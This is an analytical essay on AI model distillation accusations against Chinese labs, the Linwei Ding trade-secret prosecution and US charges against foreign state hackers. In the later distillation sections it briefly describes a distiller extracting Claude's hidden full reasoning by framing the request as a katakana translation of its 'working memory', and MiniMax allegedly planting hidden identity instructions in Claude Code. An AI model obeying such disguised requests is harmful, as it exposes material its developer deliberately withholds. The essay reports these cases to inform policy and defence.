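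Anthropic named a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic also sent the accusation to White House officials, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The public learned of the accusation when the press obtained a copy of the letter. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euronext.

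### Moonshot and Fable

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the company had built it by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the distillation "a heist". Kratsios said Moonshot had "a sophisticated internal platform" that let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also alleged that the company had trained on restricted Nvidia servers, some possibly in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disputed that claim, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

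*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that Kratsios published no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. He also did not explain how the government knew, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (CyberScoop, 2026). A description of an internal platform suggests a source inside the company or its network. Protecting that source would be a good reason for silence, but it leaves readers with only Kratsios's word for the accusation.

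Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop before publication, but its employee Randy Xian replied on X. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright.

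Xian's calculation favors his employer, because Anthropic announced Fable on 9 June, which leaves about five weeks. That is too little time to train a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch on Fable's answers, so the strongest version of the charge is implausible. But developers often add another model's answers late, when they are refining a model they have already trained, and five weeks could be enough for that.

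The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China's government also rejected the accusation and insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently.

### The agencies' warning

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process and generate) since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies build models.

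The agencies listed which American models each company had used and for what. They said Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable to train K3 and from GPT-4o to train the earlier K2. StepFun used nine models from Anthropic and OpenAI to improve its coding. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work and gave it hidden instructions meant to make it identify as a MiniMax product. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, calls the document unusually specific for a public intelligence product.

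Specific allegations are still not evidence, and some of these are hard to follow. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have the right models and the wrong dates, though readers cannot check. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so training on its answers requires no false account or proxy. Such mistakes and loose categories don't show that the central claim is wrong, but they make it easier for the accused to dispute, and the agencies should have removed them.

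The agencies' only allegation about the state's role was that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and they did not give their grounds alongside it. This came closer to implicating the Chinese state than any other accusation over distillation in 2026, but it fell well short of what Mandiant had alleged about Unit 61398.

### China's answer

China's foreign and commerce ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, attributed China's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance" and told Washington to stop its smears. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique by which AI models everywhere learn from one another, and said American companies had themselves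 disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. It accused Washington of politicising an ordinary commercial matter to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry offered talks between equals, but promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accuses Washington of forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government and military to justify more sanctions. Chen and Li (2026), who report his views in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the advisory offered no evidence.

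The fullest criticism comes from scholars at Fudan University, who wrote in May, before the Moonshot accusation. They see a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the models Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of OpenAI's models or from users' conversations with them, and nobody called it theft. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model, Composer 2, and did not admit that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found the Kimi name in its responses.

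They also argue that distillation cannot explain China's progress. Distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on particular tasks, but it does not transfer a design or make a model cheap to run. The scholars credit DeepSeek with original work on both. They suspect the American laboratories are protecting their returns. A company that spends billions of dollars training a model has much to lose if a competitor can approach that model's abilities for far less.

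Some of these arguments are persuasive. A laboratory that invented new ways to handle long texts was clearly doing more than copying, which counts against the agencies' description of distillation as the core of these companies' work. The comparisons with Composer 2 and Alpaca are weaker. Moonshot publishes its models' weights so that others can build on them, whereas Anthropic does not sell access in China and its terms forbid the conduct it alleges. Alpaca was a small academic project that its makers restricted to non-commercial research, partly because of OpenAI's terms. The Chinese replies mostly defend distillation in general, while the accusation is about false accounts and evaded bans.

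Stan observes that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies, the routing of requests or the shared subscriptions, and that no company was known to have rebutted the details. This silence suggests that the allegations are true, though less strongly than it would in court. A company could fully rebut the charge only by opening its training data to outsiders, and it has little reason to do that when the accuser has not released its own records.

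### When blame hurts

Whether naming works depends on how much the accused has to lose from it. *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (Benjamin Edwards and colleagues, PNAS, 2017) models this mathematically as a "blame game". A potential attacker knows whether he is vulnerable to blame, meaning that a public accusation would hurt him, but the potential victim may not. The attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame him.

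Blaming an attacker benefits the victim if the attacker is vulnerable. Otherwise the accusation fails, makes the accuser look weak and leaves the victim worse off. A victim may therefore be rational to tolerate an attack even when it knows exactly who carried it out. Peace is stable only if attackers are vulnerable often enough, and victims are well enough informed, that attacking isn't worth the risk.

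The model helps to explain why governments often stay quiet about thefts they have solved. For distillation, it suggests that the companies' customers matter more than the strength of the evidence. Moonshot and DeepSeek give away their models' weights and compete largely on price. Developers who chose these models because they are cheap may not care how they were trained, and in China an American accusation may even be good publicity. But the model treats the attacker as one player. A Chinese company may lose foreign business while any government behind it loses nothing.

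Usage figures suggest that the companies were not very vulnerable. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, recorded more weekly use of Chinese models than of American ones for 19 consecutive weeks up to 6 September, according to Chen and Li, so the run began in the week after NSTM-4. OpenRouter's users are a price-conscious minority, though, and a bank or a hospital might react differently. In April two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into American companies building on Chinese models, which may have deterred customers more than the accusation itself.

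### Whether the named companies changed course

Alibaba is the best test case because Anthropic published figures for it more than once. Anthropic's letter of 10 June described 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, but even if the later total includes all the earlier exchanges, more than 120 million are new. Either most of these came after 5 June, and the campaign probably grew after Anthropic complained, or Anthropic missed most of the traffic the first time.

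The later figure came from just over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, compared with almost 25,000 in the letter. If Anthropic counted in the same way both times, each account was carrying nearly 40 times as much traffic. Alibaba's operators, assuming Anthropic identified them correctly, had changed their method but kept the same aim. Anthropic's naming of their competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not deterred them either, as the campaign in the letter began two months afterwards.

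Anthropic named Moonshot in February and released Fable in June, so if the agencies are right that K3 contains Fable's data, Moonshot was still distilling months after it was named. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released two days after the advisory, mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model (Mythos is the company's restricted line). This makes the July accusation more plausible but doesn't prove that the model's answers ended up in K3.

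OpenAI's experience with DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. OpenAI first complained in early 2025, and a year later it reported that DeepSeek had continued throughout, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Anthropic's September report again included DeepSeek and Moonshot among seven Chinese laboratories, along with Alibaba and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). However, that report covers activity from December 2025, so some of it may have happened before anyone was named. There is even less evidence about MiniMax. The agencies' detailed allegations against it date from late 2025, and it is unclear whether it stopped after February.

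All these counts come from the accusers, who became better at detecting distillation during the same months. Claude also became more worth copying. Nobody knows how much distillation there would have been if Anthropic had kept quiet, so nobody can say that naming had no effect. But a strong deterrent effect should be visible, yet total recorded traffic rose from 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure to almost 200 million in September, a figure from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

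The concealment did change. Claude normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and Сизов describes how one distiller obtained the full version by disguising the request as a translation job that asked for the contents of the model's "working memory" in Japanese katakana script. Naming and blocking happened together, but blocking is more likely to have prompted such workarounds because public naming does not stop requests from getting through.

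The accusations may have helped the victims coordinate more than they deterred the accused. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft to work on safety. The September advisory urged developers to go further and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. This would make it easier to catch a laboratory that spreads its requests over several companies to avoid detection, even if the threat of being named does not deter it.

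## Prosecuting insiders, and the Google engineer's case

Officials can name a thief just by making an announcement, but imprisoning him requires police to arrest him and prosecutors to prove the theft in court. Insiders are the easiest thieves to arrest because they usually live near the company they steal from.

Linwei Ding's case is the best-documented example of an insider taking AI technology from an American company. The FBI called his January 2026 conviction the first for economic espionage involving AI, but the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict seven months later.

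### What Ding copied

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two American chip companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips (GPUs) run AI work efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that held them and the software that controlled them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as a document's author and folder, that the company's monitoring software used to recognise confidential files.

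The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, and claimed that 105 of them contained trade secrets. They sorted these secrets into seven categories, none of which included a model's weights. Some covered Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and the machines and software built around it. Others covered its GPU systems and a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers. Together, the documents described how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

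The two sides disputed how much this would have helped a competitor. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, the prosecution argued that the technology was secret and extremely valuable, and an MIT computer scientist testified on its behalf. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system, or even parts of it.

### Two companies in Beijing and Shanghai

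The Wire China, a business magazine that followed the trial, gives the fullest account of Ding's career outside Google. In 2020 he began corresponding with a Chinese recruiter, who introduced him to six companies without success. One decided he had too little experience developing GPUs. In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that worked on training AI without pooling private data. Ding spoke to Yuan in May, the month of the first uploads.

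In June, Rongshu offered to make Ding chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. In August, Yuan asked him about Google's internal library and whether confidentiality rules applied to it. Ding replied that they applied to the documents, but not to what a person knew after leaving the job.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the two men decided to build a supercomputer for training large language models. They pitched the plan to several leading Chinese investors in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted more technical detail before judging whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu later that month. He was still employed by Google, which knew nothing about either job.

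Ding then started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. Its standard terms are $300,000 for a 7% stake, which would value Zhisuan at about $4.3m. MiraclePlus wanted references, so he gave the name of a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said he had set up the vice-president's email address himself, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before MiraclePlus was due to call.

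Ding's known dealings with Chinese state bodies came in the autumn of 2023. In early November he reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was willing to invest 10m yuan if MiraclePlus's founder also took part. The next day he met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan and a university institute in Sichuan also agreed to apply jointly for government research projects. On 24 November Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, with slides that listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and an industry-ministry think tank among the possible customers. In the slides he also promised to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

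These contacts became the main evidence for economic espionage. But he had made the last of the charged uploads more than six months earlier.

### How Google caught him

Google missed the uploads for a year and a half. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account. Google noticed these, partly because some of them contained information about its employees, and suspected that he was planning to poach colleagues.

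An investigator called Ding by video on 8 December, when it was one in the morning where Ding was. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google documents he had kept. The investigator closed the case. Ding had not mentioned the earlier uploads, the two companies or his whereabouts. An intern had been scanning his badge at the office in California so that he would appear to be there. Google's system for catching employees whose badge and computer were in different places failed to flag the discrepancy.

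That month Ding downloaded the trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer, booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned. Days before his flight, someone who has not been publicly identified told Google about his pitch in Beijing. Google's investigators searched his network history and quickly found the old uploads. The company contacted the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next morning, the day before he was due to leave.

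Google already had the evidence in its logs, but its main monitoring system records about three trillion data points a day, and nobody had a reason to look at Ding's older activity until the tip. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American intelligence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". In fairness, Google reported the theft within days of learning the full story, though it learned the story because Ding had promoted his plans on a stage.

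### From four charges to fourteen

A grand jury charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 a superseding indictment replaced the first and charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets.

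Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the law's text does not require a government to have been involved, even though its title contains the word "espionage", Courthouse News reports. But at a hearing in April 2025 he said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative three years earlier, after a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin.

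The trial lasted 11 days. Prosecutors said Ding had stolen Google's technology to make himself rich and to help state-controlled organisations in China reach their AI goals. His lawyers described him as an engineer who took notes for his career and wanted to start a business, as many people in Silicon Valley do. His lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

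Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. They did not need any for the theft charges, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is itself a crime. On 29 January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to find him guilty on all 14 counts.

### What each crime requires

Economic espionage and theft of trade secrets are separate crimes under sections 1831 and 1832 of the federal criminal code. They cover the same acts and differ mainly in whom the thief means to help.

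| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without permission | The same |
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, a body it controls or its agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
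| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend or know of it | No requirement |
| Link to trade | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No requirement |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5m |

Section 1831 is in some ways the easier law to use. Prosecutors do not have to show that the owner would suffer, or that the foreign government ordered the theft, paid for it or even knew about it. A state-owned company or public research institute can count as a body the government controls. However, prosecutors do have to prove what the thief had in mind about that government when he committed the crime.

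### The missing proof

Every count in the indictment covers the period from June 2022 to 17 April 2023. This caused no difficulty for the theft counts. In a 29 June 2026 order denying Ding a new trial, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his future company when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

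For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to connect those uploads with the Chinese state, but nearly all their evidence came from September to December 2023. They tried two ways of linking that evidence to the uploads.

Prosecutors first argued that Ding's later conduct revealed an earlier plan. If he was courting state bodies in November, a jury could infer that he had them in mind when he copied the files. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, said it would be "remarkable" to find that no rational juror could draw that conclusion. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports that Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap". In between, Ding had gone through a failed fundraising effort, left one company and founded another, so his plans in spring 2023 may well have been different.

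Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the secrets to his own computer. By then he had met the state bodies and was applying to the Shanghai talent programme. But Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could be a second theft. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the downloads to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with "a few sentences" at trial.

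On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. A judge may acquit a defendant whom a jury has convicted only if no rational jury could have found the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Chhabria wrote that Ding's colleagues had no known government ties and that nothing at trial indicated Ding meant to hand trade secrets to an official. By late 2023, the judge wrote in a passage quoted by MLex, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

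The timing argument is persuasive. The remark about making money is easier to dispute, because the law also covers a thief who knows a government will benefit, and a state body that buys a powerful supercomputer presumably benefits from it. If Ding had made the same pitch to Lingang Group before he copied the files, his profit motive alone should not have been a defense.

Ding's amateurishness probably helped him win a partial acquittal. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, conclude that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government. A man who drifts from one scheme to the next leaves little evidence of a settled plan, such as the messages, payments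 or instructions that an insider working for an intelligence service might leave.

Prosecutors can still use section 1831 after the ruling. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. A conspiracy charge concerns an agreement to steal, so prosecutors can use evidence from the whole period of the agreement. Section 1831 also punishes possessing a secret while knowing it was stolen. Ding still had the files in November 2023, when he was meeting state companies. An indictment that covered that period and relied on possession might have survived, although Chhabria's other doubts would have remained.

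### Less than a year in prison

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison on the seven theft counts. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. The legal maximum was $250,000 for each count, or $1.75m in all, so even the higher figure is less than 2% of that total.

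Ding's prison term was also far below the limit. The 14 original convictions carried up to 175 years if served consecutively, and the seven that survived carried up to 70. Those totals are mostly theoretical, since judges usually let such sentences run at the same time, but his term is only a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft.

The judge could still have imposed ten years after the espionage convictions were overturned, so their loss does not by itself explain such a short sentence. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* predicted that the outcome would depend on how the court valued the secrets and whether it thought the engineer intended to use them commercially. There was no proof that Google had lost a sale or that a competitor had received a file. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu had offered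 him, a tiny sum compared with the cost of developing an AI supercomputer.

Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors may also appeal against the acquittal, and if they won, the court could restore the jury's verdict without another trial. When the ruling came out, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

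### Sentences in similar cases

American sentences for stealing trade secrets vary widely. In 2010 the former Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung received more than 15 years for economic espionage. The three engineers in the table, who were convicted only of theft, received far less.

| Defendant | What he took | Conviction | Prison | Fine and restitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI supercomputer designs | Seven counts of theft, after a trial | 12 months less a day | $2,500 or $25,000, and about $189,000 |
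| Chenguang Gong | Missile-detection technology | One count of theft, after a guilty plea | 46 months | $100,000 and $77,408 |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car plans | One count of theft, after a guilty plea | 18 months | $95,000 and about $756,000 |

Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. They included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and for helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His sentence was nearly four times as long as Ding's, even though he pleaded guilty, which normally earns a shorter sentence. The military use of the technology is a likely reason. His conviction did not require proof that any state was involved.

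Levandowski took his files to the American company Uber, and no foreign government was involved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* notes that prosecutors charged him with 33 counts before he agreed to plead guilty to one. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he served any of the sentence. Together with Ding's case, this suggests that a link to China does not automatically bring a heavier punishment.

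A conviction for economic espionage does not guarantee a long sentence either. Zheng received two years. An Israeli citizen who had conspired to steal semiconductor design data in Arizona was sentenced to time served in June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

Taiwan and South Korea treat the theft of chip technology more severely. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and the process was then its most advanced. Prosecutors sought prison sentences of 14, nine and seven years. One defendant had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. Prosecutors alleged that he had obtained the secrets from former colleagues to help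 his new employer win orders, but did not allege that Japan's government was behind it. In December they also charged the subsidiary and sought a fine of about $4m.

In February 2025 a court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for leaking memory-chip technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chipmaker with state investors. Later that year prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung's memory chips. They alleged that one engineer copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which would have left monitoring software even less to detect than Ding's method did. The state investment in CXMT makes a government interest in the technology plausible but does not prove that officials ordered the theft.

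Both countries have laws that impose heavier penalties for taking designated technologies abroad. Prosecutors have to prove what the thief took and where he meant it to be used, but not that he wanted to help a foreign government. Such a law would have suited the evidence against Ding, who had told investors that he would build his platform in China. But it would also treat an engineer who joins a foreign competitor much like one who works for a foreign intelligence service, even if the competitor is from a friendly country, as in the TSMC case.

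### What a would-be thief can learn

Ding received a prison term of just under a year and must pay about $190,000 in restitution. He is also a convicted felon who may lose his right to live in the United States, and he is unlikely to work again for a company with secrets like Google's. Someone with a well-paid job and a family in California could reasonably find these consequences frightening, even if the prison term looks short.

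The chance of being caught is less frightening. Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime found that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Ding nearly escaped. He copied files for nearly a year without setting off an effective alarm, then talked his way out of the first investigation. If the tip had reached Google ten days later, he would already have been in Beijing, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

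A more careful thief would avoid most of Ding's mistakes. Ding had to seek publicity because he needed investors and customers, but an insider who copies files for an intelligence service needs neither. Prosecutors therefore probably catch a larger share of careless entrepreneurs than of professional spies, and the number of convictions is a poor guide to how much state theft occurs.

The ruling of August 2026 may also lead thieves to avoid foreign officials until after they have copied what they want. Prosecutors could then struggle to prove economic espionage unless they found an earlier sign of the plan. The advantage to thieves is limited because they would still face ten years for each count of theft, and a single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

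### What a conviction costs a state

Ding's sentence did not punish the Chinese government, which was not a defendant, and prosecutors did not prove that it had known about the theft. The State Department later separately sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to him, over Beijing's objections.

If Ding's lawyers were right that he never passed on the files, the FBI kept them from reaching anyone in China when it seized his devices and he missed his flight. The prosecution would then have been more useful for denying China the files than for deterring other thieves, although Ding could have shared what he remembered during his earlier visits.

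Such cases mainly raise the price a state must pay to recruit an insider. In a hypothetical example, an engineer would want $5m to make up for a year in prison and the end of his career, and thinks he has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The risk adds $1m to what the state must pay him. If he would want $35m for a seven-year sentence, the risk adds $7m. Both sums are small compared with the $1bn that the stolen model was worth in the earlier example.

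Some people will refuse to steal, however much they are offered, if they believe they could go to prison. When a developer lets thousands of engineers read its design documents, as Google did, a recruiter needs only one of them to agree. The recruiter may find nobody willing if only a few dozen people can copy a model's weights.

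## Charging foreign officers who are out of reach

The FBI could arrest Linwei Ding because he lived in California. Most officers and hackers who steal for a foreign government work from their own country, which will not hand them over. American prosecutors charge some of them anyway, knowing that the cases will probably never go to trial.

### Five officers in Shanghai

In May 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, announced charges against five members of Unit 61398, the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had exposed the year before. Prosecutors alleged that the five had hacked American companies, including the nuclear engineering firm Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and the aluminium producer Alcoa. According to WABE's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?*, the officers allegedly took the companies' litigation strategies as well as their trade secrets.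 Litigation strategies have little military use, so the case suited Washington's distinction between spying for security and spying for profit.

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) identifies the charges against the five army officers as the first public American charges that explicitly blamed a foreign state for hacking. The officers have never stood trial, so the army's role remains an allegation, although Mandiant had separately concluded that the army was involved.

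The United States had charged foreign spies before, but mostly undercover agents working on American soil. Machtiger (2022) explains in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* that the government usually did not charge those who spied from an embassy under diplomatic cover. Few American allies have followed the US example of charging state hackers. Germany issued an arrest warrant for a Russian military hacker, but Swedish prosecutors declined to pursue others because they had acted for the Russian government. The US Justice Department holds that breaking into a computer is a crime even if the intruder is an officer of a foreign army.

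### What a charge does without an arrest

Charging a foreign officer makes evidence public. To bring charges, prosecutors must convince a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause to believe the accused is guilty. They must also be prepared to prove the case at trial, which rules out much secret intelligence. Charges against state hackers have included their photographs, internet searches and messages to superiors. This gives outsiders far more to examine than Kratsios offered when he accused Moonshot on X. However, a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and if the accused stays in their own country, no defence lawyer challenges the evidence.

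A charge also puts officers at risk of arrest when they travel. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in their rental car. The Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. Hinck and Maurer think the Dutch did not send the men to the United States because American prosecutors had no charges ready. Prosecutors charged the four that October, so if they were caught on a similar trip now, they could face trial in an American court. This risk matters most for thefts that require someone to meet an insider or get close to a building. A charged hacker who works from an office in Shanghai can keep his job, though he loses foreign holidays and the chance of a career abroad.

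A charged officer's employer may lose more than he does. After the American, British and Dutch governments published the names of Russian officers, the investigative group Bellingcat used a vehicle registration list to identify 305 possible colleagues. Spy agencies may also stop hiring a freelancer once his work for them is public. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the Ministry of State Security. The company disbanded a month later, though its staff could have taken their skills elsewhere.

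A charge can give other parts of the government evidence to support sanctions, and it shows other countries what conduct the United States objects to. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two people with hacking for China's Ministry of State Security in a 12-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. Two US cabinet members cited the case when they accused China of breaking its 2015 promise, and twelve allied governments issued statements condemning China's conduct.

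All these effects except the threat of arrest depend on making the charge public, which also warns the accused to stay at home. Prosecutors can instead keep the indictment sealed and wait for him to travel. This improves their chance of catching him, but the charge deters nobody while it is secret.

### The few who were caught

Su Bin worked for a small aerospace company and helped hackers in the Chinese military find valuable files on the C-17 cargo plane and the F-35 fighter. Canadian police arrested him in June 2014, a month after the charges against Unit 61398. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, he admitted taking part in a conspiracy that involved Chinese military officers, so a participant's admission supports the claim of state involvement, not just an untested accusation. The Washington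 Times (2016) reports that his plea agreement limited the sentence to five years and that the judge gave him 46 months and a $10,000 fine.

Yanjun Xu was a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. He invited foreign aviation experts to give talks at Chinese universities, paid their expenses and asked them for technical information. While the experts were at dinner, his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms. In 2017 he met an employee of GE Aviation, whose composite engine fan no competitor had managed to copy. The FBI then took over the employee's side of the correspondence. Xu asked for design information, then for a list of the files on the employee's work computer. Belgian police arrested him on 1 April 2018, when he went to Belgium with cash to meet the employee.

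Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A jury convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. This is the clearest proof of state involvement in any of these cases, because Xu was a serving officer and prosecutors showed at trial that he was working for his government.

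Xu had served a third of his sentence when President Joe Biden released him in November 2024 "in the national interest" (*Executive Grant of Clemency*, Biden, 2024). Biden freed Xu and two other Chinese prisoners in exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. Beijing said the United States had wrongly detained its citizens. Yang Haiying, a professor in Japan, called the swap a form of "hostage trading", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange* (2024).

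The United States had made similar concessions before Xu's exchange. A court convicted a Soviet agent of spying in California in 1939, and he went home two years later at the State Department's request. President Barack Obama pardoned Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had hacked an engineering company in Vermont, as part of negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. An officer who expects his government to arrange a swap has less to fear from a 20-year sentence, and his government has a reason to keep foreigners in prison whom it can trade. Still, Xu spent more than six and a half years in custody, and China had to release three prisoners to get its own three back.

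Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Washington's request in July 2025, while he was on holiday in Milan. American prosecutors unsealed his indictment only after the arrest, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*. They accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 and of taking part in Hafnium, a campaign that broke into more than 12,700 American organisations through flaws in Microsoft's email software.

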